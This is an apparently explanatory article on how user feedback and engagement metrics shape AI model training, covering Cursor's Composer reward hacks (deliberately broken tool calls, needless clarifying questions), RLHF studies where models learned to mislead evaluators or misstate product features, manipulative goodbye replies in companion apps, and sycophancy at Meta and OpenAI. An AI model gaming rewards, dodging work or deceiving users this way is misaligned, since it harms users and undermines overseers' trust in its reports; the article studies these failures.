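The team found stock phrases such as "OMG" in 4.1% of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2%. It wrote software to reduce repetitive phrases in both the fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement-learning prompts, and their frequency in live traffic fell by 60%.

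### What a week of engagement leaves out

Seven-day tests are normal in the industry and usually get the direction of an effect right. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities largely agreed that effects seldom change sign later. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

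The size of an effect is less stable. Novelty can inflate it, as when a notification badge at Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. Other effects grow slowly. A change in how a social media platform ranks content can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only $1 - 2^{-7/30}$, or about 15%, of it is visible by day seven. Meta's 8.8% and 19.4% could therefore overstate or understate the lasting change.

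Changes in content quality are among the known exceptions where short-term and long-term effects go in opposite directions. Facebook switched off several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then more than recovered within three months. Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbots may pose a similar problem. A character that flatters or provokes users could have the same effect as clickbait, and a week would be too short to detect it.

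Longer tests would still measure engagement, not benefit. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta started from. They adjusted its internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, for example in how much it joked, claimed feelings or showed interest in the user. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

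At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided such behaviour. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, a decline of about 0.36 points per session. A test that stopped after the first five sessions would therefore have found an average lead of about 10 points, more than twice the final lead.

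Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship. Yet after four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who talked to the more formal versions. Because people can go on wanting something they enjoy less, even a four-week engagement test might have favoured the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues did not study Meta's characters, and their participants chatted on an agreed schedule instead of whenever they chose.

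Users can also send extra messages because they are irritated. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps, which did not include Meta's. The chatbots answered 37% of them with guilt, a teasing hint or another tactic to keep the user from leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger drove the effect, not enjoyment, and the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app. In Meta's tests, every message a user sent while trying to leave would count towards depth, and the reply that provoked it would score higher on a prediction of whether the user will continue within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues do not report how their models respond to goodbyes.

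The researchers also don't report how often the characters told users something false. They monitored length, tone, refusals and adherence to the character's description, and the benchmarks tested knowledge with exam questions rather than real conversations. If a cooking character gives an unsafe temperature for chicken and the user goes on to ask about dessert, the A/B test counts only the extra message.

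## Training continuously on live use

Meta released a new version of its social chat model about once a month, a long enough gap for its reward model to go out of date. Cursor cut the cycle to hours, first for Tab in September 2025 and then for its coding agent, Composer, in March 2026. A short cycle keeps the data fresh, but a flaw in the reward can also change the product within a day.

### When Tab should stay silent

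Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wanted Tab to speak only when a programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting, and they chose its rewards (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence) to produce that threshold. In general, if an accepted suggestion earns $a$, a rejected one costs $b$, and the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion pays when

$$ap - b(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

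With Cursor's numbers, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Setting both numbers to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 50%.

This reward is a better target than the acceptance rate. In a hypothetical example, Tab could make a suggestion at 100 moments. Its suggestion has a 90% chance of acceptance at 10 of them, a 40% chance at 50, and a 10% chance at the other 40.

| Rule | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
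|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always speak | 100 | 33 | 33% | 8 |
| Speak above 25% | 60 | 29 | 48% | 14 |
| Speak only when nearly sure | 10 | 9 | 90% | 6.5 |

Moving from the first rule to the second raises the acceptance rate by almost half, but only because the model withholds its suggestions on the hard cases. The code it writes is the same as before. A developer who trained on the acceptance rate itself would end up with the third rule, which withholds 24 suggestions that programmers would have accepted.

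Making fewer suggestions could also explain nearly all of the real Tab model's 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers would have rejected all of the 21% of suggestions it dropped, the rate would have risen by 1/0.79 − 1, or about 27%, without any improvement in the remaining suggestions. Programmers would still benefit, because wrong suggestions interrupt their work. The model may also have improved some suggestions while dropping others that programmers wanted. The two published figures are consistent with both cases.

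### Why the data has to be fresh

A small example shows how the policy gradient turns key presses into a change of weights. Suppose that in one kind of situation Tab shows a suggestion with probability $q$, and a single weight $\theta$ controls $q$ through the function $\sigma$ that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Silence earns nothing, so the average reward is $J = q(p - 0.25)$, and its gradient is

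$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)(p-0.25)$$

The last factor sets the direction, so training makes Tab suggest more often where $p$ is above 25% and less often where it is below. The other factors set the strength. They multiply to 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ and to about 0.01 at $q = 0.01$. This creates another form of the exploration problem, because a model that has almost stopped making some kind of suggestion gets a signal about 25 times weaker to start again, even if programmers would now welcome those suggestions.

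The formula is correct only if the logged choices came from the model now in training. Suppose that, in situations where programmers accept only 20% of its suggestions, Tab used to show one half the time, and a few updates have reduced that to 10% of the time. The correct gradient is now 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.0045. If Cursor reused the old log without correction, half of the events would still contain suggestions, so the gradient would be 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.0225, and the update would push the model five times too strongly towards showing nothing.

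Reweighting by propensity would fix this one-weight example, but it becomes unstable for long outputs, so Cursor collects fresh user reactions instead. Few companies have enough traffic to do the same. Cursor's Tab averages 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in one cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

### From single edits to whole tasks

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments, which, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, imitate the computer well but its user poorly. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, gave another reason to train on live use in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: models can sometimes tell that an environment is simulated, and they behave differently in it.

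In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, which Cursor retrained through its five-hour loop, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. If the first figure is relative and 80% of edits had persisted before, about 82% did afterwards. Cursor gives no margins of error, and faster responses may have pleased users even if the code was no better. Persistence is also measured only on edits the agent made, so it can rise when the agent avoids difficult edits, just as Tab's acceptance rate can rise when Tab makes fewer suggestions.

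### Two flaws in Composer's reward

Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe both as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose an accepted result gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a real attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a broken call, which gets 0, scores better.

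Training can teach a behaviour that never appeared in the training data, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1. When training lowers the probability of genuine attempts that failed, that probability shifts to other outputs, including broken calls, which training does not penalise.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples, but the size of the penalty matters. In the example above, a penalty of 0.3 would still make a broken call the better choice on any task with a success rate below 35%, while a penalty of 1 would always make the task worth trying.

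The second hack was harder to recognise because asking a clarifying question is often the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave it a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate stabilised, though they don't say what they changed.

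Meta's models of user reactions had the opposite fault. They scored clarifying questions low because users tend to give a thumbs up only to the finished answer. A loop can therefore train a model to ask too many questions or too few, depending on how the developer treats turns in which the model asks instead of acting.

This happened for the same reason that Tab sometimes shows no suggestion. Each product had an option with a reward of zero, and training made the model more likely to choose it wherever acting had a negative expected reward. Cursor had deliberately included that option in Tab.

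### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because the reward depends on the whole product, from the logging code to the rules that interpret a user's reaction. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report that helps Cursor repair the reward.

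They acknowledge that their argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, which it didn't in either of Composer's hacks. They also say that monitoring, rather than user complaints, caught the decline in editing.

Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations as well as in live use. Composer 2.5 trained on tasks that required rebuilding a feature deleted from a codebase. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Automated monitoring tools helped engineers find and diagnose both cases, so users may not be the most important part of exposing cheating.

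Users can help catch the faults they notice. Someone who asks for an edit and gets a fourth question immediately knows something is wrong, and may say so even if the reward function ignores it. But if Composer hides an error message without fixing its cause, the user may not notice and may keep the edit, which the training loop then counts as a success.

The speed of the loop makes this worse. A short cycle keeps the training data fresh, but finding out whether code works often takes longer than one cycle. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour. If a hidden fault surfaces after three days, Cursor may have trained as many as 14 further checkpoints by then.

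*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team, partly supports Cursor. It calls users "the most faithful verifiers" and considers their judgements relatively hard to game because they reflect whether the code was useful. But it also argues that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training hard on an imperfect measure, and that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. If so, each of Cursor's fixes will last only until a stronger model exploits another gap.

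### What a live loop cannot do alone

Cassano called Cursor's live training "pretty inefficient". It uses very large steps, and expensive processors sit idle for long periods while it waits for users' reactions to the current checkpoint.

Training on live use also allows only one attempt at each request. In a simulation, a developer can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. If two of 16 attempts succeed, training can favour whatever those two did differently. A single user rejection doesn't show whether the attempt was poor or the task was too hard for any attempt to succeed. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies the computing infrastructure, added that a bad attempt in the product spoils someone's work, whereas one in simulation wastes some computing time.

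A live loop can't build a model from scratch either, because people won't use a bad model and so won't supply feedback. Cursor first teaches its model reasoning and tool use in simulation. Cassano also expects the cycle to lengthen again as agents take on longer tasks, because a user who returns after several hours can't respond until then. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback on these tasks to be rarer but clearer, because it will concern a finished result.

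Cursor has since announced that SpaceX has acquired it, completing a process that began in April 2026. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product took the name Grok Build on 30 November. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with agents, and the model is meant for finance and legal work as well as programming.

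### GitHub Copilot's slower loop

GitHub releases new Copilot models every few months and uses programmers' behaviour mainly to decide which model to ship. The months between releases give it time to reconsider what it measures. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and don't later delete.

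Acceptance rate and retained characters can rank the same suggestions differently. If programmers accept a 10-character suggestion 60% of the time and always keep it, they retain an average of 6 characters each time it is shown. If they accept an 80-character suggestion 30% of the time and keep three quarters of it, the average is 18, so the longer suggestion ranks higher on retained characters despite its lower acceptance rate. GitHub reports that its new model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

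An early version of Copilot's reinforcement learning favoured long completions too strongly and filled them with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those comments. GitHub doesn't attribute the problem to its new metric, which counts retained characters, and the reward covered the code's quality, relevance and helpfulness, not users' live reactions. But the metric has a similar weakness, because users can easily accept a harmless comment and have little reason to delete it.

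Copilot also has a counterpart to Tab called next edit suggestions. A large reasoning model grades each suggestion to provide the training reward, and GitHub then uses A/B tests with users to decide whether to ship a new version. GitHub tested nearly 30 candidates over the summer of 2025 without finding one good enough to replace the version from May. The table compares its three releases with Cursor's. The last column multiplies the two changes, assuming that both are relative and that programmers worked as much as before.

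| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

Only Copilot's April release clearly led programmers to accept more suggestions. The May release responded to complaints that Copilot interrupted too often, so it succeeded by reducing interruptions while keeping the number of accepted suggestions steady. Still, Cursor's live reinforcement learning and GitHub's slower method reached nearly the same result. The published results don't show that Cursor's faster loop led to any improvement that GitHub's method would not have.

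GitHub had earlier run into the opposite problem with next edit suggestions. It first trained the model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review, but the model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. Finished code doesn't show the order in which someone wrote it, so GitHub had to record volunteers' editing sessions instead.

### Learning from what people kept or disliked

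An accepted or rejected suggestion gives little information about what the programmer wanted instead. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, recover this from the code. Their system, built for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, records the text before and after the cursor when the assistant makes a suggestion. It waits until the programmer has moved on, then takes the text now between those two passages. A language model trims this to a sensible length for a suggestion, another check removes unsuitable examples, and the assistant is trained to imitate the rest.

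Sometimes the model should suggest nothing, so its training data included some empty answers. With 50,000 examples, one empty answer for every ten containing code worked best. With more empty answers, the model withheld suggestions too often.

Over five months of improvements to this method, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent Cloud's own programmers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users, so the model hadn't merely learned one company's habits. Dong and colleagues call such measures "un-gamifiable", which is hard to accept after GitHub's experience. The share of code written by the assistant rose only from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent. One would expect a much larger rise if the assistant had kept making as many suggestions of the same length, so some of the gain in acceptance probably came from fewer or shorter suggestions.

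The final code can also be a poor example to train on. Dong and colleagues warn that it may be a temporary workaround, and if the programmer accepted a faulty suggestion without fixing it, the model is trained to imitate the fault.

The results so far all measure how users react. *The Verification Horizon* offers better evidence that feedback can make code more correct, because it scores the trained models on software tasks checked by tests. Its data consists of coding sessions in which human labels mark each stretch of the agent's work as positive, neutral or negative. The negative stretches still contain a lot of competent code, and leaving them out lowered the average score on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, from 41.8% when the model imitated everything to 37.2%.

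A method that lowers the probability of the negative stretches, relative to a frozen copy of the model, did better than plain imitation. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for imitation, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%. These figures come from each method's best checkpoint, so they are probably somewhat inflated. The gain came from offline training on stored sessions, so a developer can evidently learn from users' feedback without releasing a new model every few hours.

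### OpenClaw-RL: training on the next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a research system from Princeton University, shortens the loop further. It trains an agent on whatever follows each of the agent's actions, whether a user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. The name refers to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on people's own computers, but the research is independent of that project (The Decoder, *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*).

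A judge model reads each action together with what came next and scores it 1, −1 or 0. If the next message also explains what should have been different, the judge condenses it into a short hint. For example, a user might write that the agent should have checked a file first. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and asks the same model how probable each token of its answer would now be. The hinted version acts as a teacher for the unhinted one. For each of the most likely tokens $v$, training uses the difference

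$$\Delta_v = \log \pi(v \mid \text{prompt and hint}) - \log \pi(v \mid \text{prompt})$$

and raises the token's probability if the difference is positive. If the hint lifts a token from 2% to 20%, $\Delta_v$ is about 2.3. In the personal-assistant experiments, the researchers cap it at 1 so that no single token dominates the update. The system writes several hints and keeps the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens least, because hints that pull too far make training unstable.

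The full method combines the scores, which cover most turns but carry little information, with hints, which are rarer but more specific. Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, with hints aimed at particular faults. For example, when the agent called a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools. One such mistake among hundreds of calls would hardly affect the final reward, but a hint corrects it at the point where it happened.

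Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the personal assistant only on simulated users. A language model played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The system trained after every 16 examples. The researchers counted how many sessions it needed before its first reply suited the user three times in a row.

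| Method | Three users sharing one model | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints combined | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes about the user | 14.5 | 15.1 |

For a single user, changing the weights was no faster on average than keeping notes, and notes are much easier to inspect and delete. Changing the weights had an advantage only when three users shared a model. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the three users' goals support one another. The extra data from the other two users' sessions may also have helped. The users also set different kinds of task, so the model could tell from the request which style to use. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two people want opposite things from the same request.

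The model could also easily satisfy the simulated users without doing better work. An answer counted as AI-like if it had bold text or numbered lists. Grading counted as insufficient if it was shorter than 100 tokens, and as friendly if it used phrases such as "well done!". In one example, a comment that had only confirmed the correct answer became several sentences of praise with emojis.

The judge model is told to score an action as good if the user says thanks or moves on, and as bad if the user asks for any change. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, the judge would therefore score the first recipe as bad. It would also score a wrong answer as good if the user accepted it and moved on. A tool call that runs without an error also counts as good, so an agent might raise its score by making harmless calls that achieve nothing, the opposite of Composer's broken calls.

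In separate experiments, the researchers trained agents on tasks with checkable outcomes, using a reward that combined the final result with the judge's score for each step. Compared with rewarding outcomes alone, this raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve competition mathematics, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operated a computer's graphical interface. The second agent was tested on the same tasks it had trained on. The personal assistant's reward, by contrast, came entirely from the judge.

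## How models drift towards what users accept

When a product counts acceptance as success, a wrong answer that the user believes earns as much reward as a right one. Acceptance therefore depends both on how often the model is right and on how convincing it is when it is wrong:

$$A = q\,a_R + (1-q)\,a_W$$

Here $q$ is the share of answers that are right, and $a_R$ and $a_W$ are the probabilities that users accept a right answer and a wrong answer, respectively.

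Suppose an assistant can give plain answers or polished ones, which sound more certain and leave out doubts.

| Style | Correct | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accepted overall | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 6 |
| Polished | 70% | 95% | 70% | 87.5% | 21 |

Training on acceptance would favour the polished style, although it is less accurate. For every hundred answers in that style, users accept 5.5 fewer right answers but 15 more wrong ones, so the whole gain in acceptance comes from wrong answers. This can happen without the model aiming to mislead anyone, because training makes accepted outputs more probable.

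The formula also shows how small changes affect acceptance. In the plain style, one more correct answer in a hundred adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 acceptances, while making wrong answers one percentage point more convincing adds 0.2. In the polished style, the same changes add 0.25 and 0.3. Once errors are convincing, improving accuracy adds fewer acceptances than before, and making errors still more convincing adds more. A confident tone may also be easier for a model to learn than facts it lacks.

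How far the model drifts depends on how hard the developer trains it. If it starts with an even mix of the two styles and the penalty for leaving the reference model has strength $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimum in Lambert's lecture puts the polished style at 72% of answers, and accuracy falls from 75% to 72.8%. With $\beta = 0.01$, nearly every answer is polished and accuracy falls to 70%. For light training, the same formula implies a simple rule for any trait $g$ of the replies, such as confidence, flattery or length:

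$$\Delta \bar g \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

The left side is the change in the trait's average. The covariance is positive if, before training, replies with more of the trait tend to earn a higher reward $r$. So a trait that merely accompanies approval will grow too, even if it did nothing to earn it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives formal conditions for one such trait, agreement with the user, and connects preference data to a tilt in the reward and then to drift in the model's behaviour. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's judgements.)

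The ranking of the two styles reverses if users notice enough errors. If they recognised every wrong answer, they would accept 72% of plain answers and 66.5% of polished ones. If a check, such as running the code, exposes only a share $d$ of the errors that users would otherwise have accepted, acceptance is $0.72 + 0.06(1-d)$ for plain answers and $0.665 + 0.21(1-d)$ for polished ones. Users then accept plain answers more often only when $d$ is above 63%. If the check exposes half of these errors, they still accept more of the polished answers, 77% compared with 75%.

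### How often people notice errors

People often fail to notice errors in chatbot answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. On participants' five-point ratings of accuracy, correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63.

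When the researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, the gap in trust between correct and wrong answers grew from less than 0.1 standard deviations to nearly 2, so people cared a great deal about correctness but could barely detect it. Among those who saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence, high confidence raised the accuracy rating by 0.15 points, about as much as being correct did, even though the researchers had assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was right. These participants were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, so people with more at stake might check more carefully.

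Talking with an assistant doesn't necessarily help people judge whether it is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some people were told the right answer after each conversation. They came to side 67% of the time with assistants that had always been right, and 21% of the time with assistants that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and a good track record gave the assistant no advantage.

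In the last conversation of the first experiment, the model always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be chance. If $a_R$ and $a_W$ are that close, acceptance is almost no evidence of correctness. But a model told to persuade is an extreme case. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

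A user's knowledge can change the result. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations in which people had chosen between replies. Only 12 replies contained factual claims, and 9 of those replies had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. But an expert on Italian comics kept challenging the model until it made something up, and recognized the fabrication. Another user dismissed correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. For that user $a_R$ was low, and training on their choices would push the model away from the truth even if its errors were unconvincing.

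*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes how people on a ChatGPT forum caught the model flattering them. Some compared its answers with other sources or noticed that it changed its position when they reworded a question. One entrepreneur tested it with weak business ideas, and it supported them all. These methods all take effort or prior knowledge, and people who didn't notice the flattery wouldn't have posted about it.

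### Experiments that trained models on approval

The best-known experiment is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. Paid evaluators then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each story answer and ten for each program.

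| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The judges were paid more for correct verdicts and spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness does not explain the result. After training, the models fabricated more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

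Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and described serious flaws in a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on whether an argument sounded good.

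The three repeated the story task with general chatbot preferences, this time using full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Training on preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human judgements or the other two setups.

In the LessWrong version of the post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers reply that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is stronger, because someone who asks a chatbot what a long report says has usually not read it, and so judges the answer without knowing the source, as the reward model did.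 But a competent developer would at least let the model read the report. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither the model nor the judge has the facts, and is poor evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on feedback from users, rather than from paid annotators, has caused the problem in real products.

A later experiment isolates the timing of feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer could see at most their prices. A larger language model played the customers and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers separately scored each outcome: −1 for a product that lacked what the customer needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

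When the simulated customers judged the conversation straight away, their satisfaction rose during training while the average purchase score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When the customers judged the conversation only after learning whether the product met their needs, satisfaction and the purchase score rose together. An assistant can raise a customer's expectations with a false claim without changing the product the customer receives.

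In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measured what the assistants trained on immediate satisfaction claimed about the cheapest product. These are the results for one of them:

| What the assistant could see | Said the product had the feature, before training | Said the product had the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
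| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's answers to direct multiple-choice questions suggest that it kept much of the information but stopped reporting it faithfully, rather than simply becoming confused. The two papers used the same trained models, so they are one body of evidence, and simulated customers supplied all the training feedback. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the assistant could see the product information and learned to misstate it anyway, and the flaw in the 2024 experiment does not apply here.

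*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) took the approach further by rewarding models only for changing someone's beliefs. This substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward was the same for honest and dishonest persuasion. Combining guidance on strategy, better initial training and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded could make models both better behaved and more persuasive. Dishonesty is therefore not always the most effective way to persuade people, but a reward for approval alone does not discourage it.

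### Meta's test with Love reactions

Meta has run the clearest public test of what happens when a developer gives approval more weight. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. The training also rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3).

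| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Each version answered about a million prompts from real users. The 95% interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, so it barely excludes zero. The interval is also calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The aggressive version's gain is much more clearly above zero, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

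The helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. If the scores follow the standard formula for preferences, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time. Some of this noticeable but limited loss may have occurred because the model had more goals to balance.

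Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version learned to sometimes say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!" after every message.

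These goodbyes probably earned very few hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version said "bye" about 21,000 more times than the baseline and received 280 more hearts. If saying "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart from the usual 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 21 of those 280. The habit grew because it accompanied approval in the training data, as the covariance rule predicts, even though saying "bye" did very little to win approval. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, since reactions rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

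Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. They concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style. The A/B test counted hearts and did not measure whether answers were true.

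Yet the reward model predicted users' behaviour very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for Love reactions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in those reactions in live tests. Meta's version 12 failed because its reward model no longer predicted what users liked, whereas this one predicted it correctly and live reactions went up. Improving a reward model can make it better at predicting what users approve of, but doesn't make the answers they approve of more likely to be true.

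### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The second gap appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

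OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

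Individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user approval scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.24 to 0.10. If one change moves ten percentage points of weight to approval, the honest reply still wins, by 0.21 to 0.15. After a second change of the same size, the flattering reply wins by 0.20 to 0.18. A developer who tested each change alone against the original weights would not have seen this reversal.

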